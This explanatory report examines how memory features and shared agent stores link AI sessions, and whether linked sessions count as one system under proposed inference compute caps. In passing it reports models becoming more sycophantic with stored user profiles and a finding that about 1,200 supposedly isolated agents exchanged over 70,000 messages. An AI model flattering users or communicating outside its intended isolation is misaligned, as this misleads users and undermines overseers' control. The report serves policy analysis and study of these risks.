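# Memory, learning from users and the independence of AI sessions under inference compute caps

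## Inference caps and the idea of a separate session

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a procedure for combining them with other numbers that represent text. Training is the process of finding good values for the weights, which takes enormous calculations over weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Engineers measure the computation for both in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second.

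One model can serve millions of people at once, and each person normally gets a conversation unconnected to anyone else's. A session is one such conversation, or one run of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision), from first input to last output. How separate sessions are matters for privacy and product design. It would also matter legally if governments adopted an inference cap, a limit on how many operations per second one AI system may perform while it runs. A company with ten million sessions in progress is running either ten million small systems or one very large one, and under a cap the difference could determine whether its service is legal.

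Most proposals for international limits on AI concentrate on training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU*. Four give numerical thresholds, and all four would forbid training runs above a certain total amount of compute. Only two would also forbid running a system above a certain speed: Anthony Aguirre's, at 10^20 FLOP/s, and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, at 10^19 FLOP/s.

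The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is an example of the training-only kind. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 3×10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limited computation instead. A training limit applies to a model once, however many people use it, whereas an inference cap requires measuring use and deciding which uses to count together.

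### Aguirre's two limits

Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology. He sets out two limits in "How to not build AGI", the policy chapter of his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The first, 10^27 FLOP, applies to the total computation behind a model's output, including its training, and no trained model had reached it when he wrote. The second, 10^20 FLOP/s, applies to the rate at which a system computes its outputs. He offers both as starting values that governments could adjust.

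By his rough conversion, about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common data-centre chip, deliver 10^18 FLOP/s, so the inference cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. Operators would have to start reporting at 10^18 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the cap. The appendixes to Keep the Future Human prohibit any model above either limit until an international agreement raises it, and they give developers who stay at or below a tenth of the limits a way to avoid the strictest liability rules. The size of "one system" would therefore affect a company's reporting duties and liability well before the system reached the cap.

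Aguirre is worried about a runaway to superintelligence, by which he means AI more capable than large groups of top human experts working together. He uses total computation as a proxy for a model's capability, while the rate limit restricts how fast and how hard the model can work once it exists. Aguirre (2023) had already called for a bound on running speed in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, an essay he later expanded into the 2025 text. In the expanded version, he explains the worry with a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does, so that she cannot keep up with what the company is doing, let alone direct it. He also describes a possible stage of AI development in which groups of AI systems improve themselves over hours to weeks by finding better ways to organise. He lists the inference rate as the factor limiting that stage.

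Another reason to limit inference as well as training is that recent models do better on hard problems when they compute for longer before answering, so an operator can get more out of a legally trained model by using more compute to run it. Aguirre estimates that o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in late 2024, spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle of the ARC-AGI test, a set of abstract visual problems. A competent person solves one in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds. To match that pace, o3 would have needed about 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the cap. The estimate is a guess from outside the company, but it gives an idea of the sort of activity he wanted the cap to cover, in which a great deal of computation is applied to one problem at once.

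He calls the caps "a somewhat blunt tool" because they use computation as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Unless the caps are quite low, he does not expect them to stop AI that could seriously disrupt society. Better algorithms would also make the caps less effective.

The wording of the cap also makes it hard to tell what counts as one system. In 2023 Aguirre wanted to limit how fast an individual neural network runs, but by 2025 the limit applied to an "AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)". The broader unit fits a concern he had from the start. He warned in his 2023 essay that many capable systems running in parallel, and able to communicate and share what they understand, would probably amount to a superhuman system. If the limit covered only single networks, a developer could comply by running a thousand copies that send each other messages.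 Once the limit covers connected networks, its scope depends on what "connected" means. The appendixes give a formal test, based on tracing every computation that could have changed an output, but the ordinary meaning of the word allows a wide range of interpretations.

The narrowest reading treats each session as its own system. Hardly any chat service would then come near the cap, and neither would a large group of agents dividing a research project among themselves, provided each agent stayed small. This doesn't fit the cap's purpose very well, because it misses the large groups of communicating agents that worried Aguirre. The broadest reading treats all copies of a model as one system. A company could then break the law just by gaining users, even if no conversation became faster or more capable. This doesn't fit the purpose well either, because the cap would restrict a service that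 a few million people use for help with homework.

Hardware limits do not determine whether two sessions are separate either. Aguirre suggests that allow-lists built into chips could enforce a speed limit by letting each chip exchange data only with certain others. This would cap the size of a cluster, which works well against large training runs because they need very fast connections between chips. But a written note about what happened in a session may take up only a few kilobytes, and it can travel between two clusters over an ordinary network, through servers that contain no AI chips.

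### What happens during a session

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of one. The text it can read while producing an answer is its context. When a user sends a message, the service assembles the context from its standing instructions, the conversation so far, the new message and anything else it inserts, such as a document or a search result.

The model first passes all of these input tokens through its weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes this stage, called prefill, as building a "KV cache", a temporary store of intermediate results that lets the model avoid processing the same text again for every new token. The model then calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The software adds that token to the context and repeats the process until the answer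 is complete.

Ordinary inference reads a model's weights but doesn't change them. A chatbot can refer to something from ten messages ago because the earlier messages are still in its context. When the session ends and the service discards the cache, nothing from the conversation remains in the model, and the next user starts with the same weights.

The company may well keep a transcript, which matters for privacy. The transcript affects other sessions only if somebody trains the model on it or places part of it in another session's context.

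A session can also include more than one stream of text. Aguirre describes arrangements in which one instance of a model proposes several solutions to a mathematics problem, another checks them and a third writes up the result. Each instance reads what the previous one wrote, so all three contribute to the final answer, and there is little doubt that their work belongs to one session. The hard cases involve sessions that different people started for different purposes.

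Sharing chips does not by itself pass content between sessions. Epoch AI notes that one machine processes many users' text in parallel, but each user's context and cache stay separate, and the users share only the model's weights.

### Common causes and links

Sessions of the same model resemble each other because they share the same weights. They have the same turns of phrase and the same gaps in knowledge, and they tend to make the same mistakes. If a million people ask a question that the model gets wrong, most of them may receive the same wrong answer. This can look like evidence of one large system, but the sessions would resemble each other even if none had ever affected another.

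Two sessions are linked if a change in how one went, with the weights and all other conditions at its start held the same, could have changed the other's output. If it could not, whatever they have in common comes from elsewhere. Two copies of a textbook from the same print run contain the same misprint, but they are not linked in this sense, because a correction pencilled into one never appears in the other. Readers who borrow the same library copy are linked, because a correction made by one is seen by the next.

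Common causes can also do harm. A flaw in the weights appears in every copy of a model at once, and copies might act in concert without exchanging anything, because each reaches the same conclusion from similar input. A rule that covered only links between sessions would not address these risks.

Still, the distinction seems the right place to start for a limit on computation. A million unlinked sessions that each work on the same problem from scratch do not build on one another's work. One of them may find a solution by chance, but the others gain nothing until somebody passes it on. If sessions are linked, one can begin where an earlier one stopped, and computation done for one user can add to what the system can do for the next.

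### How many sessions fit under the cap

As an illustration not based on any particular product, suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, meaning the weights it uses for a given token. Many designs use only a fraction of their weights for each token. A common rule of thumb is 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, one for multiplication and one for addition. Suppose also that a session produces 100 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

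- Per token: 100 billion × 2 = 2×10^11 FLOP.
- Per session: 2×10^11 × 100 = 2×10^13 FLOP/s.
- Sessions at the cap: 10^20 ÷ (2×10^13) = 5 million.

Those 5 million sessions are all producing text at the same moment. A session uses almost no computation while its user reads or types, so the number of open conversations could be several times higher. However, the calculation leaves out the computation used for processing the input. Including it would lower the estimate, and the reduction could be large for agents that go through long documents.

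The same session can serve as a measure for the other speed thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

| Threshold | Proposal and consequence | Example sessions at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues: licence required | 5,000 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Keep the Future Human: reporting and closer oversight | 50,000 |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues: prohibited | 500,000 |
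| 10^20 FLOP/s | Keep the Future Human: prohibited | 5 million |

Aguirre's own figures would give far fewer than 5 million sessions. He estimates that processing text at a human pace takes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, so only 10,000 to 100,000 sessions would fill the cap. He bases this partly on a leaked figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token for the original GPT-4. By the rule of thumb, that would imply 280 trillion active parameters, but Aguirre himself says the largest models have up to trillions of weights. If the leaked figure should have been in billions rather than trillions, the implied size would be a plausible 280 billion. He also cites a later Nvidia figure of 3×10^14 FLOP/s for a model of comparable quality, which would allow about 330,000 sessions. The figure of 5 million is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it will grow if models become more efficient. According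 to research that Aguirre cites, the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that pace, 5 million sessions would become 12.5 million within a year.

On any of these estimates, a single ordinary conversation uses a tiny fraction of the cap, one five-millionth in the worked example, but a large service as a whole could exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. One per cent of those is about 200,000 chips, which could perform twice the capped number of operations per second even if they were no faster than H100s. An operator of that size could exceed the cap with one enormous calculation, as in the o3 estimate, or with millions of modest conversations. The total is the same in both cases, but whether the conversations should be counted together depends on the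 links between them.

A session's output depends on the model's weights, the context and some randomness in choosing tokens, so one session can affect another only by changing the weights or the context. Two kinds of link work through the context. Personal memory carries notes from a user's earlier sessions into that user's later ones. A shared store holds notes or documents that the sessions of many users or agents can read, and that some of them can add to. Two other kinds work through the weights. In retraining, a developer uses collected conversations to produce a new version of the model after weeks or months. In online learning, the weights of a model in service change within hours or less.

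## Memory that follows one user from chat to chat

ChatGPT, Claude and Google's assistant Gemini all have persistent memory, which keeps information about a user after a session ends. Suppose a user mentions on Monday that she is vegetarian. When she opens a new conversation on Thursday to plan a dinner, the service adds a note about her diet to the context, and the model suggests dishes without meat. The weights are the same on both days, but the two sessions are linked, because without Monday's conversation she would have got the same suggestions as a new user.

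### How a remark reaches a later chat

The service first has to choose what to keep. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Users seldom make the choice themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries and searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a share of 4.64% among 7,051 memory updates. A keyword search misses requests in unusual wording, but it would have to miss a great many to change this conclusion.

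How soon one chat can affect later ones depends on when the system writes the memory. Some systems write it during the conversation, so the next session can use it. Others write it in a separate process that runs later, perhaps once a day.

Copying a long transcript into every new session takes a lot of compute, so the service usually condenses it. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five commercial assistants, points out that companies do not publish the details, but academic work gives an idea of the procedure. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversation from each of 38 students, averaging 34,416 tokens per student. A model then read each student's conversation in pieces of 5,000 tokens and built up a profile as it went.

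When a new session begins, the service can insert a standing summary, or it can search the stored text for passages that match the new question and copy only those into the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison found that ChatGPT automatically put details of earlier chats at the start of every conversation, while Claude fetched them with search tools that users could see it using. ChatGPT has since become more selective, and OpenAI now says the system looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response.

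After that, the model processes the note like any other input. The example model, which has 100 billion active parameters, uses 2×10^14 FLOP to process a 1,000-token note, as much as it uses in ten seconds of writing.

### ChatGPT and "dreaming"

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test of saved memories that February, and the feature launched in April. ChatGPT saved separate notes, such as a teacher's preference for 50-minute lessons, and wrote them only during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the current system, describes these notes as dependent on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. That seems to conflict with the 4% of entries that followed an explicit request. The notes also became outdated. ChatGPT might store that a user was in Singapore and keep recommending restaurants there after she had flown home.

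In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads a user's chat history and compiles memories from it. This was the first version of what OpenAI calls dreaming. In June free users got a lighter version that provided continuity only across recent conversations. For the next year dreaming supplemented the saved notes because it did not work well enough alone.

The system OpenAI released in June 2026 uses dreaming throughout. It writes a continuous prose profile of the user, divided into subjects such as work, hobbies and travel, whereas the old system kept a list of facts. It also revises the profile as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over, even if the user never mentions it again.

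OpenAI evaluates three abilities: carrying facts forward, following preferences and staying current. To test the first, it gives the model a request that depends on something the user said earlier, such as which underwater camera she owns, and checks whether the answer uses the fact correctly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that success at recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Following preferences improved from 31.4% to 71.3%, and staying current from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. OpenAI designed these tests itself, and all three reward the model for using memory, so they would not detect an answer that got worse because the model had too much information about the user.

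Saved memories required computation only during a user's conversations, while dreaming adds computation between sessions. OpenAI says it cut the compute needed to serve dreaming to Free users by a factor of about five, which made it practical to offer them the new system.

OpenAI gives this ratio without an absolute amount, but the earlier figures allow a rough illustration. If the example model reads once through the 34,416 tokens of an average student in the study by Jain and colleagues, it performs about 7×10^15 FLOP, as much as in nearly six minutes of writing. Doing this once a day for 100 million users would take 8×10^18 FLOP/s on average, or 8% of Aguirre's cap. Reading only each day's new text would take about a fourteenth of that, and a smaller model would need even less. Even so, a cap that covered only the computation used to answer users would miss this work, and including it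 would require assigning it to a session.

### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction with Claude, which used to summarise a user's chats in the background every 24 hours. On 25 August 2026 (McNeal, 2026, *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat*), Anthropic released a version in which Claude writes to memory during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, her next chat starts with the new date. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the memory as a list of short files, one per topic, which the user can read, correct or delete.

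The same release extended memory to Cowork, where Claude carries out longer tasks such as preparing a budget or a slide deck. Chat and Cowork now share one memory, so each can use what Claude learned in the other, but only if Cowork runs in the cloud rather than on the user's own computer. A user can explain in chat how her team defines its metrics, and Cowork can apply those definitions in every report it builds later.

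By default, Anthropic keeps sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics out of Claude's memory, and Claude does not store some information, including government ID numbers and immigration status, even if the user asks. But memory is reaching more users. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* (November 2026), it is on by default for individual plans and for members of most organisations created since 31 October 2026.

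Google's most recent change is the launch of Memory Summary, which the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported on 11 November 2026. This page in the web version of Gemini sorts remembered information into categories such as work, travel and fitness. Users can add, change or delete entries and check when Gemini recorded them.

### Which sessions a memory joins

OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* states explicitly that memories belong to individual accounts and do not transfer to other users, even colleagues in the same company workspace. This is OpenAI's description of its own design, and nobody outside the company can inspect the servers to check it. If a user merges a personal account into a company workspace, her memories move with it and remain hers.

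Several people may use one account, as when a family shares a login. Users can also choose to work in a shared project, which is a shared store of material that several people's chats draw on. ChatGPT keeps members' personal memories out of shared projects.

Users can block some of the ways information passes between chats in their account. ChatGPT offers temporary chats, which stay out of the history. OpenAI originally described them as neither using memory nor adding to it. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users now choose before the first message between a "personalized" temporary chat, which can read existing memories, and an "unpersonalized" one, which cannot. The technology site Notebookcheck found both options on a free account in Germany on 29 August 2026. Neither kind adds to memory, but OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and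 saving the chat turns it into a regular one.

OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that chats in a project with project-only memory can refer to each other, but they cannot use memories or conversations from outside the project, and outside chats cannot use theirs. On most plans, the default setting lets information pass both ways. Claude's projects also have their own memory, but by default they read the account's general memory too, and chats outside a project can use what Claude learned inside it. The user has to turn this sharing off to keep a project separate.

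Some of these settings block a link in one direction only:

| Kind of chat | Can earlier chats affect it? | Can it affect later chats? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, regular, memory on | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT, temporary, personalized | Yes | No, unless the user saves it |
| ChatGPT, temporary, unpersonalized | Only in rare safety cases | No, unless the user saves it |
| ChatGPT, project-only memory | Only chats in the same project | Only chats in the same project |
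| Claude, memory off for this chat | No | Only if a later chat searches the history |

OpenAI makes a safety exception to all its memory controls. In rare, high-risk situations, ChatGPT may draw on limited context from earlier conversations even if the user has turned memory off. A rule requiring complete separation between a user's sessions would therefore conflict with a feature meant to protect that user.

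Stored memories can also leave an account in ordinary messages, such as email. In a proof of concept by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini wrote emails containing stored facts about an invented user that did not appear in the session where it wrote them. Of 83 facts, 59 reached the recipient at least once. The test used prompts meant to draw the information out, so it does not measure how often this happens in normal use. But if the recipient's own assistant reads the emails, one user's memory could enter another user's sessions. The account boundary limits what the company's software inserts into a context, but not what people and agents send to each other.

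### What remains after deletion

A fact may be stored in several places, and deleting it from one leaves the other copies. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the saved memory leaves the chat, which ChatGPT may read again. OpenAI tells users to remove the fact from both, as well as from the memory summary, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only reduces future references and deletes nothing. If a user turns off the use of chat history, OpenAI schedules the information it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days. In Claude, memory entries also remain after the chat they came from is deleted, although a user can delete them one by one or reset the whole memory.

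Jarin and colleagues tested how this works in practice. In June and July 2026 they created accounts for two invented people and mentioned 83 personal facts about them in ordinary conversations, without asking the assistant to remember anything. The facts had unusual values, so the assistant was unlikely to guess them. They then deleted the chat history, leaving only the separate memory, and asked about each fact several times. Afterwards they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

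| Assistant | Facts stored | Facts visible in the memory list | Correct recall, chats deleted | Correct recall, chats and memory deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

A fact counted as stored if it appeared even once, either in the memory list or in an answer. The recall columns show the share of all answers to direct questions that contained the fact, so they are lower. The fifth assistant, the companion chatbot Replika, still gave the fact in 13.4% of answers after full deletion.

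For ChatGPT and Copilot, full deletion made surprisingly little difference within the two days. An old session can therefore go on affecting new ones for at least two days after the user has tried to delete its information. The short wait is the test's main weakness, because OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, so the information may still disappear later. The memory list is also an unreliable record of what carries over between sessions, since ChatGPT showed only about half of what it had stored. Gemini showed nothing at the time, and it would take another test to establish whether its new summary page is complete.

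### How memory changes answers

Remembering a user's diet changes an answer in the way the user wants, but memory can also change answers to questions unrelated to the stored facts. Jain and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from an internet forum whose members had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models received the questions without context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a profile distilled from that history.

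Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 36% of the time, and GPT 4.1 Mini 73%. The profiles raised these rates by 45, 33 and 16 percentage points, respectively. The full conversations changed them by only 2 to 12 points. Neither the profiles nor the full conversations significantly changed GPT 5.1's rate.

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. They also built the profiles themselves, so the figures do not measure the memory of any commercial product. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length made Gemini 2.5 Pro more sycophantic by 9 points. This matters for deciding whether sessions are linked, because a long context can change a model's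 behaviour whatever the earlier sessions contained.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also points to the condensing step. Its benchmark uses artificial conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, and checks whether the model later strays from the correct answer. Across three memory systems and five models, memory increased sycophancy more than plain chat history did, and extracting memories from the conversation accounted for a substantial part of the increase. This may be because a summary can keep the user's opinion and lose the discussion around it. The process that writes the memory therefore influences later sessions, in addition to what the user said.

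### How much a memory can carry

There is a simple upper limit on the information in a note. Suppose that a model's vocabulary, the list of all tokens it can read, has 100,000 entries. A note of 1,000 tokens can then take 100,000^1,000 different forms. One bit distinguishes between two possibilities, so the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of that number:

1,000 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 1,000 × 16.6 = 16,600 bits, or about 2 kilobytes.

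Real notes carry far less information, because nearly all of those forms are gibberish. By the same measure, the average student's two weeks of conversation could hold about 572,000 bits, so a 1,000-token profile has room for 3% of it. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 trillion bits, about 100 million times the capacity of the note.

The limit applies to what the service inserts at one time. If the service searches the chat history, it can fetch a different 1,000 tokens for every question, and OpenAI sets no separate limit on how much history ChatGPT can refer to. The context size then limits a single session. Some models accept more than a million tokens, which would allow 16.6 million bits.

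Even a small memory can hold the result of a lot of computation. An agent might spend a night trying 50 ways to repair a program. Recording which one worked takes six bits, and the next session can start with the answer.

Personal memory stays far from the inference cap because it is shared only among one person's chats. These mostly take place one after another, and the cap limits operations per second, so Monday's conversation is not added to Thursday's. If a user had 20 sessions producing text at once, the example model would perform 4×10^14 FLOP/s, or 1/250,000 of the cap. Agents could raise this number considerably, since one account might start many tasks that read the same memory, but even 10,000 tasks at once would use only 0.2% of the cap.

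## Memory stores shared by many users or agents

A company can give all its customer service agents one collection of notes. If an agent records that a refund form no longer works, every agent that later searches the notes can avoid the form, whichever customer it is serving. Unlike personal memory, which links the sessions of one person, a shared store can link as many sessions as its owner allows, including sessions that run at the same time.

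### From a query to the context

Most stores hold far more text than a model can read at once, so each session has to find the few passages it needs. This usually takes four steps.

1. **Query.** The software uses the user's message as a search query, or the model writes a query of its own.
2. **Search.** A keyword method such as BM25 ranks passages by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The alternative is to have a small model turn the query and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the software looks for the passages whose lists are closest to the query's.
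3. **Selection.** The software keeps only the best matches. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, take up to 25 candidates from each collection, rank them again with a second model and keep five.
4. **Insertion.** The software copies the selected passages into the context.

One note can save many sessions from repeating the same work. If the example model spends an hour solving a problem and records the solution in 100 tokens, a thousand other sessions can read the note, and each may save that hour.

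### Read-only libraries and writable stores

A store that agents can write to can link their sessions, because what happens in one session can end up in the context of the next. A handbook that agents can search but not change is a common source, like the weights, and does not link the sessions that read it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, express this with three functions. In slightly simplified notation:

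- Reading: z = R(S, u, x)
- Answering: (y, a) = f(u, x, z)
- Writing: S′ = W(S, u, x, y, a)

S is the content of the store, u the user and x the request. The search R returns the passages z, and the agent f uses them to produce an answer y and any actions a, such as changing a database. The writing step W then updates the store to S′. A read-only library has no writing step, so S is the same for everyone and one user's request cannot appear in the passages that another user's agent retrieves. With a writable store, the next session reads from S′, which may contain something from the previous user's request. Changing that request could change the next user's answer, so the two sessions are linked.

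The link can also run in one direction. A session that can read a store but not write to it can be affected by the sessions that do write, but cannot affect them. Even a library that no agent can change may slowly carry information between sessions if employees read the transcripts and correct the handbook.

### Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents lets developers run Claude as an agent without building the surrounding software. Each session starts with an empty context. In April 2026 Anthropic added memory stores, and its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says they let agents learn from every session and share what they have learned.

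Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store as a collection of text documents. The agent sees the store as a folder and uses its ordinary file tools to work with the documents. The agent's standing instructions include a short description of the folder's location and contents. A session can read and write to a store by default, but developers can limit it to reading. The file system then rejects any changes the session attempts, so the restriction does not depend on the model following an instruction.

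A developer has to attach the stores when a session begins, but the service keeps their contents in sync while the sessions run. Two agents running at the same time can therefore exchange information by editing a file that both can read, without sending each other messages. To prevent conflicts when both try to correct the same note, a program can include a fingerprint of the version it read with its update. If another session has changed the note since then, the fingerprints do not match, and the program has to read the new version before trying again.

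Every change creates a record of the new version and the session that made it. Each session's event log also records what that session read. A developer could use both records to find which session wrote a note and which sessions opened it, although older versions of a note may disappear after 30 days. To undo a change, the developer copies an earlier version back into the store. This corrects what future sessions read, but sessions that already used the wrong note may have sent emails or changed other files because of it.

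The developer decides how many people's sessions share a store. Anthropic suggests one store for each user, team or project, and perhaps a read-only store for the whole organisation. Each store belongs to a single workspace, a division of a developer's account, so the feature does not pool notes from all of Claude's users. A session can have up to eight stores, each with up to 10,000 documents. If each document were a 1,000-token note, eight stores could hold about 1.3 billion bits by the measure used for personal memory, or about 1/1,200 of the bits in 100 billion 16-bit weights. A single session would read only a small part of these notes.

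The list of stores and permissions covers the links a developer set up on purpose. Links that no provider designed can also arise. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Anthropic's launch post says that Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97% with memory. Rakuten also reports 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency. Rakuten supplied these figures, and Anthropic, which sells the product, published them without giving the number of tasks or defining an error. The figures also do not show how much of the improvement came from agents sharing notes, since an agent that reads only its own old notes can also avoid repeating mistakes.

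### Reviewing many sessions at once

Agents that write notes as they work see only their own session. Over time the shared store fills with duplicates and contradictions, and nobody notices a mistake that occurs once in each of fifty sessions. To address this, Anthropic announced a process called dreaming on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). OpenAI uses the same word for the process that compiles one ChatGPT user's memories, but Anthropic's version can combine the sessions of many agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says dreaming can find recurring mistakes, ways of working that several agents have arrived at, and a team's shared preferences.

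Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how Claude produces a new memory store from an existing one and past sessions. The developer selects the existing store and between 1 and 100 sessions. Claude reads the transcripts together with the store, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds any new patterns it finds. The developer can inspect the new store and then attach it to future sessions or delete it. The process takes from a few minutes to a few hours and is still in research preview.

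Human approval is optional. By default the process leaves the old store unchanged, but Anthropic's technical reference for developers lists a setting that writes the result straight into it. If that setting is on and the process runs on a regular schedule, lessons from many sessions can reach all later sessions before anybody has read them.

Dreaming also allows a session with read-only access to influence the new store, because the process takes its information from transcripts and the developer can include that session's transcript. A rule based on write access would have to cover dreaming as well as the agents' own permissions.

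The review requires little computation compared with the sessions it joins. If the example model reads 100 transcripts of 30,000 tokens each, it performs 6×10^17 FLOP. Spread over an hour, this uses compute at about the same rate as eight sessions producing text. The real figure would be higher because Claude also has to write the new store and may reread some transcripts.

Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, found in its own tests that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold with dreaming. Anthropic published this figure too. A completion rate cannot exceed 100%, so the agents must have completed at most about 17% of the tasks before. The notes contained workarounds for particular file types and patterns for using particular tools. A few such instructions may be enough to prevent many failures that share a cause, so the figure does not imply a sixfold improvement in legal work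 generally.

### Learning with frozen weights

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much agents can improve through a store while their weights stay fixed. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the store they tested, Spark, but they have released their data and test software so others can check the results.

They used 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a public test of customer service agents. The agent talks to a customer played by another model and can look up or change records in the bank's database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Nobody tells the agent the bank's rules in advance, so it has to find them in a library of about 700 policy documents. Even the best models solve only about 25% of the tasks at the first attempt.

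Each agent went through the full set of tasks four times. Tablan and colleagues compared three conditions:

- In the baseline, the agent could search the policy library but kept nothing from earlier conversations.
- With verdicts, the agent learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and wrote a lesson in the store. After a failure it could only record what to avoid, because it did not know the right answer.
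- With corrections, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

The agents wrote each lesson as a rule describing a situation and what to do in it. They could write rules only after a conversation had ended, which kept mistakes they were confident about from entering the store during a task. In later conversations they had to search the store for rules, because the software never inserted them automatically.

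In a second experiment, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each used the other's finished store from the corrections condition and could not change it. Mistral Large is a model that organisations can run on their own computers. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model from Anthropic, did not take part in the verdicts condition because of the cost.

| Model and source of information | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Solved in all four rounds |
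|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, policy library only | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 3.1% |
| Mistral, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 3.1% |
| Mistral, corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 3.1% |
| Mistral, Claude's finished store | 28.9% | 51 of 97 | 9.3% |
| Claude, policy library only | 24.8% | 40 of 97 | 11.5% |
| Claude, corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 | 16.5% |
| Claude, Mistral's finished store | 31.4% | 46 of 97 | 16.5% |

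Verdicts alone raised Mistral's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The improvement appeared between rounds. With corrections, Mistral solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while the baseline stayed roughly level. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved in the baseline, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and 5 with verdicts alone.

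In the corrections condition, the test software supplied the right answer after a failure, and the agent turned it into a rule. The gain from verdicts is therefore a better measure of what sessions can learn from each other's work, though the agent still has to be told whether it succeeded. This feedback was always right in the experiment, but real feedback may be late or wrong, and Tablan and colleagues did not test how much that would matter.

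Even with the store's corrections, Mistral failed 62 of the 84 difficult tasks in every round. After solving a task, it solved the same one again in the next round only 65% of the time, compared with 88% in the verdicts condition. The share of tasks that Mistral solved in all four rounds did not improve in either condition, largely because of the experiment's design. An agent usually had to fail a task before it could get a correction, and one failure excluded the task from that measure.

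A more important limit is that the rules did not clearly help with unfamiliar tasks. By the time an agent reached the last tasks of the first round, the store contained lessons from most of the other tasks. If those lessons had carried over, agents with a store should have done clearly better even in that round. But Mistral solved only 9 tasks with corrections, compared with 6 without, and Claude solved 26, compared with 22. Tablan and colleagues suspect that the lessons did not carry over because each banking task depends on its own rule.

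Tablan and colleagues argue that the store did more than save the answers, because the customer behaves differently in each conversation and the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. They also cite the experiment in which the models swapped stores. But the second model faced the same 97 tasks, so the swap shows that one model can use another's notes and gives little evidence about whether those notes help with new problems.

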